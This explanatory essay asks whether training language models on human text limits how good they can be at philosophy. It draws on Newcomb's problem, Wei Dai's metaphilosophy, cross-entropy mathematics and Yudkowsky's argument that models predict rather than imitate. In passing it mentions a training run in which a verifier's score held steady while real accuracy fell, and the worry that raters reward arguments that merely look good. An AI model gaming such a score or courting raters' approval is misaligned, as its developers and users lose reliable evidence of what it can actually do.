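# Does learning from human-written text limit how good AI can be at philosophy?

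## How language models learn philosophy from text

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns nearly everything it can do in philosophy from text that people wrote. If asked whether humans have free will, ChatGPT or Claude will lay out the standard positions, raise the usual objections to each and, if pressed, defend one of them. According to one argument, called the imitation ceiling, a model that learns by predicting human writing cannot become better at a task than the people who did the writing. Philosophy is a hard case for this claim because the writers disagree about most of the large questions and have no agreed way of settling who is right. Judging the claim requires knowing roughly how the training works and what it would mean to be good at philosophy.

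### Pretraining

Training starts with a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a very large collection of text. The text usually consists of web crawls, books and articles, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token the human author wrote and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of words, the network predicts human prose very well. Researchers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model.

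A base model continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions in it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book that was not peer reviewed, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and responds with a question about the capital of Germany, because one quiz question usually follows another in the text it learned from.

A language model needs more than spelling and grammar to predict text well. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learning to predict text also picks up many facts and patterns of argument, such as the way "because" tends to introduce an explanation. What it picks up depends on the text it is trained on. They note that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. Presumably a model trained only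 on medieval commentary on Aristotle would give plausible Aristotelian ones.

Floridi and colleagues conclude from this that a model generates candidate explanations but never validates them, because it has learned which words follow which and has no separate way to judge what is true. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks that arguments of this kind confuse the training with its result. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training a model to predict the next token can produce internal processes that look nothing like guessing words. His example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents its position in the line on a helix-shaped curve in six dimensions,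 and compares that position with the line width by rotating such curves.

Alexander has the stronger argument. The training objective determines which outputs training favours, but not what happens inside the network. The worry about philosophy remains, though, because a network could still use all its machinery, however sophisticated, to predict what a philosopher would write next.

### Post-training

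Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to shape its answers. It usually begins with demonstrations, in which developers pair questions with good responses and train the model to reproduce them, by the same nudging as before. Verma describes a case in which a model learned the style of expert searchers but not their sense of when to keep searching. The training set held thousands of traces of experts using a search engine. The experts would search, find the results thin, and search again with a better query before answering. The trained model wrote tidy queries in the right style, but it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

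Next, people compare the model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces answers, receives a score for each, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores from a reward model reflect human preferences, so training on them is a good way to make a chatbot helpful and polite. It is less obviously a good way to improve a model's philosophy. Someone rating an essay on personal identity can report that it was convincing but has no independent way to check whether it was correct.

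RL can also take its score from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right without relying on the opinions of the people the model imitates. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a simple version in which developers collect questions with known answers and a deterministic program compares the model's responses with them. For computer code, the program can run tests. Because the model generates its own attempts, it may find a method that no demonstration contained, and training reinforces that method if it scores well.

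A verifier can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma also found that RL mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Those runs used small models and a handful of processors, so they are weak evidence about what large labs get from the same method.

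Known answers are hard to collect, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a way to train a model without collecting them. The procedure hides the next passage of an ordinary document, has the model predict it, and scores the prediction against the original. This works with any text, including philosophy. For a philosophy paper, however, the score measures agreement with the author, who may be mistaken, so it doesn't verify that the philosophy is correct.

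### What happens when a model answers

Once training ends, the numbers in the network stay fixed. The user supplies a prompt, which the model continues. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The wording of the prompt can change these probabilities a good deal. Adding "let's think step by step", a well-known trick that Floridi and colleagues mention, often leads a model to write out its reasoning and do better on problems with several steps. In the same way, a prompt that opens in the voice of a committed Kantian makes a Kantian continuation more likely.

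A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks from the probabilities. At low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures unlikely tokens come up more often. Suppose a model gives 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no" on a disputed question. If its picks follow those probabilities, a user who asks a hundred times will get "yes" about sixty times and "no" about forty. With the temperature near zero, the user will get "yes" every time, which looks like a settled view even though the network has not changed.

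### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of rational choice), is an example of the material from which a model learns philosophy. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. One box visibly holds $1,000, and a second, closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was that you would take that box alone. Some philosophers argue for taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million, while people who take both almost always get $1,000. Others argue for taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and you get $1,000 more by taking both whether or not the million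 is there.

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem thought the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", as quoted in Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Readers of Scientific American leaned towards one box. In his 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner reports that of the first 148 letters, 89 were for one box, 37 for both, and 5 for some form of cheating, while 17 held that the set-up or the predictor was impossible.

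### What philosophical competence consists of

Philosophical competence is the ability to draw distinctions, find objections, test principles against cases and reach well-supported conclusions on questions with no agreed method. Nozick's comments in that column show most of these skills.

Many readers wanted to block the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a rule that you may reason "I am better off either way" only if your act makes no difference to how probable each way is. The rule is appealing because it explains the mistake in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he doesn't study. He is wrong because studying raises his chance of passing.

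Nozick had once formulated this rule himself, but he gave it up because of the following case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a scholarly temperament. The man would somewhat prefer academic life to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing academia would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. Yet the rule would forbid him to argue that he is better off as an academic whether or not he carries the gene. So Nozick distinguishes acts that influence a state of affairs from acts that only change our estimate of it. A version of that distinction now separates causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, from evidential decision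 theory, which judges it by what it indicates.

Nozick then argues that his own method, finding a clear case that resembles a hard one and demanding the same verdict in both, is not enough, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also justify a different verdict. Anyone who draws the parallel must also explain why one case is less clear than the other, and that explanation must not give a reason for deciding them differently.

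*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl's prize essay on automating philosophy, adds some abilities that a short column cannot display. A good philosopher can carry a pattern of argument into a field where nobody has used it, keep a long argument coherent, and come up with new patterns. Noichl also describes philosophy as a net of linked arguments, in which accepting or denying one premise opens some positions and closes others. He judged the models of 2024 to be poor at transfer, coherence and novelty. His list of abilities is still a good one, but his verdict rests on informal trials of systems that are now two years old, and he noted that a model with markedly better reasoning came out a few weeks after he wrote.

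People who ask whether a model is good at philosophy may be asking whether it writes like a philosopher, argues well, or reaches true conclusions. Responses to Newcomb's problem show how these can differ. In a letter about the problem, Stephen Weiss proposed that taking one box maximizes expectation while taking two maximizes correct decision. This sounds like philosophy and acknowledges both sides. But as Nozick replied, it doesn't explain why the correct decision isn't the one that maximizes expectation, which was the original puzzle.

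Good philosophical arguments can also have false premises or false conclusions. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, contend that the principle behind the standard argument for taking both boxes is false, and offer a different argument for the same choice. If they are right, many able philosophers have reached the correct answer from a false premise. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends the opposite answer, arguing that someone who already expects to take both boxes has no intelligible aim that could justify doing so. Both papers are careful, but their conclusions conflict, so at least one conclusion is false.

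### Both answers, and no mark on either

More than fifty years of writing on Newcomb's problem is available as training text. Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites a 2004 article, "Newcomb's problem: the causalists get rich", and a 2021 article, "Extracting money from causal decision theorists". *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still presents the problem as two seemingly valid lines of reasoning with contradictory conclusions.

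To predict essays on Newcomb's problem well, a model has to be good at the arguments for both one-boxing and two-boxing. An essay that opens by distinguishing what an act causes from what it indicates is more likely to end in favour of taking two boxes, while one that opens with the question of why two-boxers are never rich is more likely to end in favour of taking one. Training rewards the model for predicting what the author wrote, whether or not the essay is sound. Text does carry indirect signs of quality, such as citations, favourable reviews and a journal's reputation, but these reflect the opinions of other philosophers, who are also divided.

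Looking outside the essays, by running Newcomb's problem with real money, would not help either. The two camps already agree on what each kind of chooser will probably receive, so the payouts cannot show either camp to be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists say the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, so one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper. Nozick likewise says that the letter writers who favoured two boxes fully expected to get $1,000 and still thought it best to take both.

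Other disputes leave the same kind of record. Noichl collected 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and used GPT-4o to extract the 6,059 distinct positions they defended or attacked. On the resulting map, papers that accept John Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough for understanding, cluster near papers that reject it.

Even if a century of essays had split evenly over whether there is a largest prime number, with eloquent writers on both sides, a proof checker would still identify the sound proofs. A proof checker is a program that accepts a fully formal proof only if each line follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it or how many people believe it. Unlike a verifier that matches responses against known answers, it can pass a proof of something that nobody had proved before. It takes the axioms of a proof as given,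 but mathematicians mostly agree about those.

Parts of Newcomb's problem can be checked this way. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated that, if you value money at face value, you should take one box as long as the predictor's chance of being right is at least 50.05%, and their arithmetic is correct. It is also correct to infer "take both boxes" from "choose what leaves you better off in every case." A proof checker would accept both derivations, but they start from different principles of rational choice. Philosophers disagree about which principle to start from, and a proof checker can't settle that because it takes its starting principles as given.

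## The argument that imitation limits philosophical ability

A model that has learned from every essay on Newcomb's problem can argue for either answer, and nothing outside the essays helps it choose between them. Applied to philosophy as a whole, the same thought becomes an argument that a language model can't get better at philosophy than the people it learned from:

1. A language model gets its philosophical ability by learning to predict what people have written.
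2. A model that learns to predict people's writing learns to reproduce their thinking, mistakes included.
3. To get better than the writers, a model needs a signal that marks better philosophy from worse without relying on the writers' opinions.
4. Philosophy has no such signal.
5. So a model's philosophical ability stops at the human level.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several people supplied parts of it, but Wei Dai, who supplied the most, does not assert the conclusion. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, and he has written for many years about decision theory, AI safety and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how, if at all, it makes progress. He says it is very risky to depend on language models being good at philosophy by default. This claim is weaker than line 5 because it only warns about what may happen if nobody makes a special effort.

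### Where the premises come from

Premises 1 and 2 draw a natural conclusion from the fact that pretraining rewards prediction. Floridi and colleagues reason similarly when they say that a model produces explanations without ever validating them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of premise 2, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

Premise 1 is open to doubt because the training text contains much more than philosophy. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests that much of philosophy may just be clear reasoning combined with logic, attention to the facts and a few habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. A model could learn these from mathematics or forecasting, where mistakes are easier to catch. Premise 1 avoids this objection if it covers all human writing, but premise 4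 is then true only if those other subjects provide no useful signal either.

Premise 3 has some support from outside philosophy. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), by James Tillman, examines models that keep improving when they get far more computing time for a single problem than they had in training. Tillman wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle rapid AI progress. He thinks the gains will probably go furthest where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. This is a forecast about what models do after training, but the reasoning also applies here, because a model that can't tell whether its latest attempt is an improvement can't build on it. Tillman also expects the gains to spread to new subjects as models learn to detect finer differences in quality. That possibility is a problem for the argument, since the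 signal might then come from the model's own judgment, although a model that learned its judgment from the writers may share their blind spots.

The case for premise 4 rests on a contrast with mathematics. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues that a proof can end any mathematical debate after a couple of rounds or so of finding and fixing flaws, whereas perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical problem.

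### Learning philosophy by copying philosophers

In the same essay, Dai gives a reason to think that machine learning may fail to pick up philosophy from people at all. He compares human philosophy to an unusual kind of computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by printing an answer and stopping. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a variant that can edit what it has already printed. It counts as solving the problem if it makes only finitely many edits and leaves the right answer, even if it never stops running. Someone watching it would know that the right answer will appear eventually, but would never know whether the current answer is final. Dai thinks philosophers behave much like this, because they keep changing their minds as new arguments come in and nobody can say when they have finished.

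If such a machine were your only way to solve some important problems, you would want a copy of it. Nobody understands philosophy well enough to rebuild the machine from principles, so the alternative is to train a model on its visible behaviour. Dai expects two problems with this. The machine may have internal state that you can't observe, which would make copying it very hard or impossible. You also have no good way to know the copy is close enough if you don't already understand the machine, because a copy that has matched it so far may still eventually settle on different answers.

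Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate the ones they have, and what they have heard changes how they do both. Nozick's work on Newcomb's problem includes all three. He proposed a rule, judged it against the case of the man with two possible fathers, and gave it up. The published text records those steps, but not whatever changed in Nozick that made him quicker to notice such cases the next time.

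Dai thinks evaluation may not be too hard for a model to learn, and he sees some chance that a computer could succeed by searching for the arguments that model rates highest. But he thinks proposing is hard to learn because there are too few examples, and the inner changes are hard to learn because nobody can see them. He sees no reason to be confident that a system could safely do without either.

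Dai fears that an inexact copy of the process by which people do philosophy would drift somewhere worse. This is not quite an argument for a ceiling, because an exact copy would overtake today's philosophers simply by running for longer. His point still bears on premise 2, because a model learns from what the process has produced so far, and learning to reproduce that output doesn't guarantee learning the process that corrects it.

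But hidden state is a serious obstacle only where nobody can check the result. Mathematicians' hunches are as invisible as philosophers', yet models have learned a great deal of mathematics. A proof shows that a result holds whether or not the model found it the way a person would. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Dai has since written that he isn't sure how strong the argument is.

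One reader of the essay proposed a way to check whether a model has copied human philosophical reasoning accurately. Researchers would build a series of increasingly accurate models and test them on human reasoning left out of training. If the models kept agreeing with one another and with people, that would be grounds for confidence. Dai answered that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody has yet thought to test. The test is also limited if the aim is to surpass the human writers, because wherever people are wrong, it would count an improvement as an error.

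### Badly drawn hands

Five years later, Dai returned to the subject with a comparison that doesn't depend on hidden mental states. In January 2024, image generators such as Stable Diffusion could produce impressive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai went through the usual explanations for the bad hands and asked which of them apply to philosophy. Good examples of both are scarce in the training data. Most hands in the training images are tiny, many are partly hidden, and hands make up a small share of the whole. Good philosophy is likewise a small part of the training text, and much of the text labelled philosophy doesn't help. The two cases differ in what developers can do about the shortage.

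| What would help | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Making more good examples quickly | Yes, by taking more photographs | No |
| Understanding the principles explicitly | Yes, anatomy holds no deep mysteries | No |
| Seeing easily whether results have improved | Yes, people spot bad hands at once | No |

Dai later added a note that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, which is what the middle column would suggest. He also reported that leading models still could not count the fingers in an existing picture. When shown a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Stronger models have long since replaced all four, and counting fingers is a different task from drawing them. Still, producing something and judging it are separate skills, and a model might write good-looking philosophy without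 being able to tell whether it is sound.

A commenter pointed out that Dai's claim that good philosophy is scarce could mean two things. Good examples may exist that people can recognise but that take work to find and organise, or nobody may have a clear enough idea of good philosophy to say which examples are good. Dai replied that he gives some credence to each. If the only obstacle is the work, developers could pay able philosophers to pick out the best writing, and training on it would move a model towards the best of human philosophy, though not obviously past it. If nobody can pick it out, developers can't even aim at the best human work.

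Another commenter suggested that the landscapes might be as flawed as the hands, and that people don't notice because they are less sensitive to oddities in a landscape. Philosophy may be more like the landscapes. If an essay on free will has similar flaws, its readers may never notice them.

A third objection in the same discussion was that philosophy isn't special, because economic policies are also hard to evaluate and can look good but be bad. Carlsmith replies that although nobody can yet grade a forecast about the next decade, forecasters can make shorter-term predictions and see how they turn out, or test their methods on older ones. Philosophers, and especially moral philosophers, never get this kind of feedback. They can find out that opinion has converged on an answer, but that doesn't tell them whether the answer is right. So premise 4 is most plausible for philosophy, even if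 it has some force in other fields.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that imitation limits how good a model can be at philosophy may mean that the model cannot do better than the people whose writing it learned from, that nothing pushes it to do better, or that it may do better but nobody would be able to use or recognise the result. These claims need different premises.

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become better at philosophy than the people who wrote it. This claim needs all four premises in their strongest form. The model's ability must come from human text alone, and prediction must give it nothing that the writers lacked. There must also be no other possible signal to learn from, whether from proof checkers, other subjects or the model's own judgment. A single exception would refute the claim. In *Can AI do philosophy?*,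 a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if anything in principle stopped AIs from doing philosophy better than people. The post points out that evolution never favoured people who got Newcomb's problem right, yet it gave humans a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. This analogy shows that a skill can appear without being directly selected for, but not that an imitator can overtake the people it imitates, since evolution wasn't imitating anyone.

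The more modest reading, "nothing pushes them to", makes premise 4 a claim about how developers currently train models. Developers reward models for predicting human text, agreeing with human raters and solving problems with checkable answers, and none of this directly rewards philosophy better than people already produce. A model might still surpass its sources by luck, or because other skills carried over. This reading is closest to Dai's own worry. When Forethought interviewed him in 2026, one question was whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their raw ability in coding, mathematics and science.

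Training could even make a model worse at philosophy. Dai has asked what happens if a model learns to do good philosophy in pretraining and then loses that ability in post-training, because human raters reward arguments that look good to them. Carlsmith is less worried about philosophical ability and expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire it by default, though perhaps later than people would like.

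The claim about use and recognition can be true even if the other two are false. Suppose a model has learned to do philosophy well, along with all the ways people do it badly. A prompt in a Kantian's voice tends to get a Kantian answer, so a user who wants the right answer has to know whose voice to ask for. Dai raises this difficulty when he asks how users or developers would know which philosophers a model should emulate. The claim depends only on a version of premise 4 that applies to people, that readers have no reliable way to tell better philosophy from worse.

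Dai thinks that people do often fail to recognise good philosophy. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he gives the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as an example. This will persuade only readers who already favour one-boxing, and a two-boxer could make the same argument by citing the many one-boxers. Since at least one camp is wrong, the disagreement supports Dai's general point either way, but it doesn't show which camp a user should prompt an AI to imitate.

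Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful because he thinks recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. Most people who can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy could not have written at his level. But they are recognising his skill, which they can admire while thinking he was wrong. People may also be unable to recognise philosophy that is far better than their own. In another interview for Forethought, the speakers discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own competence. They also discussed the danger that people will select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird and so lock in something mediocre. Raters would find it hard to distinguish a model that had reached a correct but strange conclusion in ethics from one that had made a mistake.

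### What "better than the writers" means

All of these claims compare models with people, so they assume some standard of better and worse philosophy. The simplest standard is truth. Bentham's Bulldog holds that philosophical questions have right answers, even though people mostly can't verify them. Whether God exists, or which theory of time is correct, doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, a model is better than the writers it learned from if it gets closer to the truth than they do. Bentham's Bulldog also holds that people already know some of these answers, for example that logical positivism is false. Serious philosophers once believed this doctrine, which says roughly that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or someone could verify it. Bentham's Bulldog gives a rough personal estimate of "maybe 60%" for the chance that people could ever create AIs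 able to find the true answers to the main questions of ethics. If philosophical questions do have such answers, the argument from imitation is a serious one, because an entire literature could share a mistake and a model trained on it would have no sign of the error.

Carlsmith doesn't want to assume that much. He is interested in what he calls human-like philosophy, the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. He prefers "human-like" to "good" or "correct" because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct treatment. One of his examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Different ways of extending our existing moral practices to this case might give different verdicts, and perhaps none is the single correct one. People may still care how an AI extends those practices, because one way is in some sense theirs. If so, teaching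 an AI philosophy is more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might arrive at similar practices.

A model could also surpass the writers it learned from on Carlsmith's standard. What people have written may be hasty, confused or inconsistent, so it differs from what they would endorse on reflection. A model might work out what follows from a philosopher's commitments with fewer mistakes than the philosopher makes. Carlsmith speaks of "superhuman human-like philosophy", meaning work that humans would find harder to evaluate.

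Under his standard, a mistake in premise 2 becomes something the writers would give up if they thought for longer. Learning from human text is then no longer purely a handicap, since the text is some of the best evidence of what humans would endorse. Premise 4 also becomes less absolute, because people can partly test what someone would endorse on reflection, for example by putting an objection to a philosopher and seeing whether she withdraws her claim. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if the truth in some area depends on our attitudes, an AI should find it easier to learn, because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. That seems too quick, since nobody can run a century of reflection to see how it ends. Carlsmith also accepts that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection, so an AI would still need to know whose reflection counts.

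It is not obvious which standard Dai has in mind. One reader, chelsea (2026), thought his Forethought interview seemed to assume moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. But when a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. He still wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, so that people can build AI that improves on human philosophy and trust its reasoning because they accept the theory. Another commenter thought such work would be more urgent if there were no right answers, since people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the job to AIs.

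People who judge philosophy by truth and people who judge it by reflective endorsement will often agree on what counts as an improvement. When Nozick gave up his rule because of the man with two possible fathers, a realist can say he discovered that the rule was false, and someone who prefers Carlsmith's standard can say he discovered that he didn't endorse it. A model could outdo the writers in this sense without settling whether to take one box or two. It would have to find a counterexample, a hidden assumption or a gap in an argument that everyone had missed but that philosophers on both sides would recognize once they saw it. Researchers can look for such cases.

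## What next-token prediction rewards

Premise 2 is that a model that learns to predict people's writing learns to reproduce their thinking, including their mistakes. Part of this can be checked mathematically, because pretraining lowers a number called the cross-entropy loss, and a few lines of algebra show which predictions minimize it.

### Cross-entropy loss

For each token in the training text, the network's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the author wrote. The loss, measured in nats, is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.92 for 40% and 3.00 for 5%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, so lowering the average loss makes the training text as a whole more probable.

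Suppose that in some context authors write the token $x$ with frequency $p(x)$, and the model gives it probability $q(x)$. The average cost is

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p(x)$ inside the sum splits this into two parts:

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The left term is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are. It doesn't contain $q$, so it is the same for every model. The right term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies. Since $\ln z \le z - 1$ for any positive $z$, minus the divergence is at most $\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)$, which can't exceed zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q(x) = p(x)$ for every token.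 So the model with the lowest loss is the one whose probabilities match the writers' frequencies.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses the same split for networks that learned to predict images, video and mathematical problems. As network size and training compute increased, the loss fell smoothly towards a constant. That constant is an estimate of the entropy, and larger models reduce only the divergence.

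Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the optimal base model as the one that matches its training distribution, the range and relative frequency of the texts it learned from. They add that matching it fully would take an impractically large amount of data. Ordinary pretraining does tend to produce a weaker property, calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Training tends to remove certain simple kinds of miscalibration because a model can lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. OpenAI found the pretrained version of GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though post-training can undo this. A calibrated model's confidence is some evidence of the truth on questions with known answers, but on Newcomb's problem it mostly reflects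 what people write.

### Forty, thirty, thirty

In an invented collection of essays on Newcomb's problem, 40% conclude that you should take two boxes, 30% that you should take one, and 30% reach neither verdict, perhaps on the grounds that the set-up is impossible. Each verdict counts as a single token, which keeps the arithmetic short. The table gives the average loss for four models.

| Model's probabilities (two boxes / one box / neither) | Average cost in nats | Part due to divergence |
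|---|---|---|
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 1.09 | 0 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 1.84 | 0.75 |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | 2.13 | 1.04 |

The model in the third row, which is confident in two-boxing, has a loss of only 0.11 on the essays that favor two-boxing, but 3.00 on the other 60%. The model confident in one-boxing scores worse because fewer essays favor one-boxing. The calculation doesn't depend on which verdict is correct, so if one-boxing is right, the model that is nearly certain of the truth has the worst score in the table.

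Training moves every model towards the first row. In the standard design, the network gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each score up or down in proportion to the difference between the model's probability for that option and the option's share of the texts. For the confident two-boxer, the push is 0.5 downwards on "two boxes" and 0.25 upwards on each of the other options, and it shrinks as the model's probabilities approach the shares.

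A model that has reached the first row gives the correct verdict as often as the essays do, which is 40% of the time if "two boxes" is correct and 30% if "one box" is. At low temperature it would always say "two boxes", the most common verdict in the essays.

### Telling the model who is writing

Few real predictions are made without context. Suppose half of the invented essays open by defining causal decision theory, and 70% of those choose two boxes, 5% one box and 25% neither. The other half open by asking why two-boxers are never rich, and of those 10% choose two boxes, 55% one box and 35% neither. Across the whole collection the shares are still 40%, 30% and 30%. A model that ignores the openings can get its average loss down to 1.09 nats per verdict, and a model that uses them can get it down to 0.84. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states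 the general rule that conditioning on more of the text never raises the entropy.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for working out who is writing and what that person would say, rather than for averaging the writers into one bland opinion. If the context names an author who has defended two-boxing in ten papers, that author will almost certainly defend it again, so the best prediction is two-boxing. If the name is instead that of a committed one-boxer, the best prediction is one-boxing. A model that gave the same answer after both names, however good its reasons, would have a higher loss than one that contradicted itself by matching each author.

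*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examines a model that learned to predict the text of chess games. Chess players have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength and run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for top professionals. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal numbers, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe did significantly better on the trained network than on a network with random weights. Evidently the model had learned to estimate the players' skill because the estimate helps to predict the next move. The researchers hypothesize that this estimate then influences which move the model picks.

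Allie, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), is given each player's rating directly, as a code placed before the moves. Each code is a blend of a "weak" marker and a "strong" one, so the code for a player rated 2000 is 40% weak and 60% strong. Changing the code is meant to change how well Allie plays.

Someone can prompt for good philosophy in a similar way, but the request is less informative because philosophical texts come with reputations rather than ratings based on wins and losses. A model that reads "by one of the great philosophers" will do well to predict what people with that reputation have written. There may also be a limit to what anyone can ask for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using predictive models safely by having them predict only humans, and accepts that this confines them to tasks "theoretically performable by some conceivable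 human or group of humans". That limit is generous, since a conceivable group could be a thousand philosophers who spend a century on Newcomb's problem. But no group like that has published anything, so a model would have to extrapolate a long way to predict what such a group would write.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are predictors not imitators* in 2023 to answer people who thought that AIs trained on human text couldn't become smarter than its writers. He argues, mainly through examples, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

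His simplest example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is infeasible for large enough primes. Hash functions, which scramble a text into a code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, create the same difficulty if a web page prints the code before the text. Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write. The author of a scientific paper copies the results from the experiment, but a predictor has to work out how the experiment came out. Authors can spend days on a paragraph, while the network has to predict each word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

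Yudkowsky also applies this to mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes can play you convincingly without being prone to them herself. A commenter replied by quoting the pseudonymous writer janus, who argues more generally that the upper bound on what a model can learn from a dataset of demonstrations "is not the most capable trajectory" in it, but the structure of the world that all the trajectories together reveal.

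Experiments support part of this. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same kind of text. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat every participant. Seven people guessed for about five hours and did not improve. Some of the gap may come from the odd way software splits text into tokens, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

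So human ability is not a ceiling on the training task. It is less clear what this implies for other tasks. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. At the time of the experiment, people still outperformed these models at answering questions and writing code, even though the models were better at predicting text.

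Critics of Yudkowsky's post mostly accepted its conclusion but disputed its reasoning. One compared next-token prediction to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player with no skill can still win a third of the time by choosing at random. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore little evidence of how well a given model will do it. Yudkowsky clarified that he was only answering the argument that imitating text can't make a model smarter than the text. He agreed that perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve is not easier in principle than perfectly predicting text.

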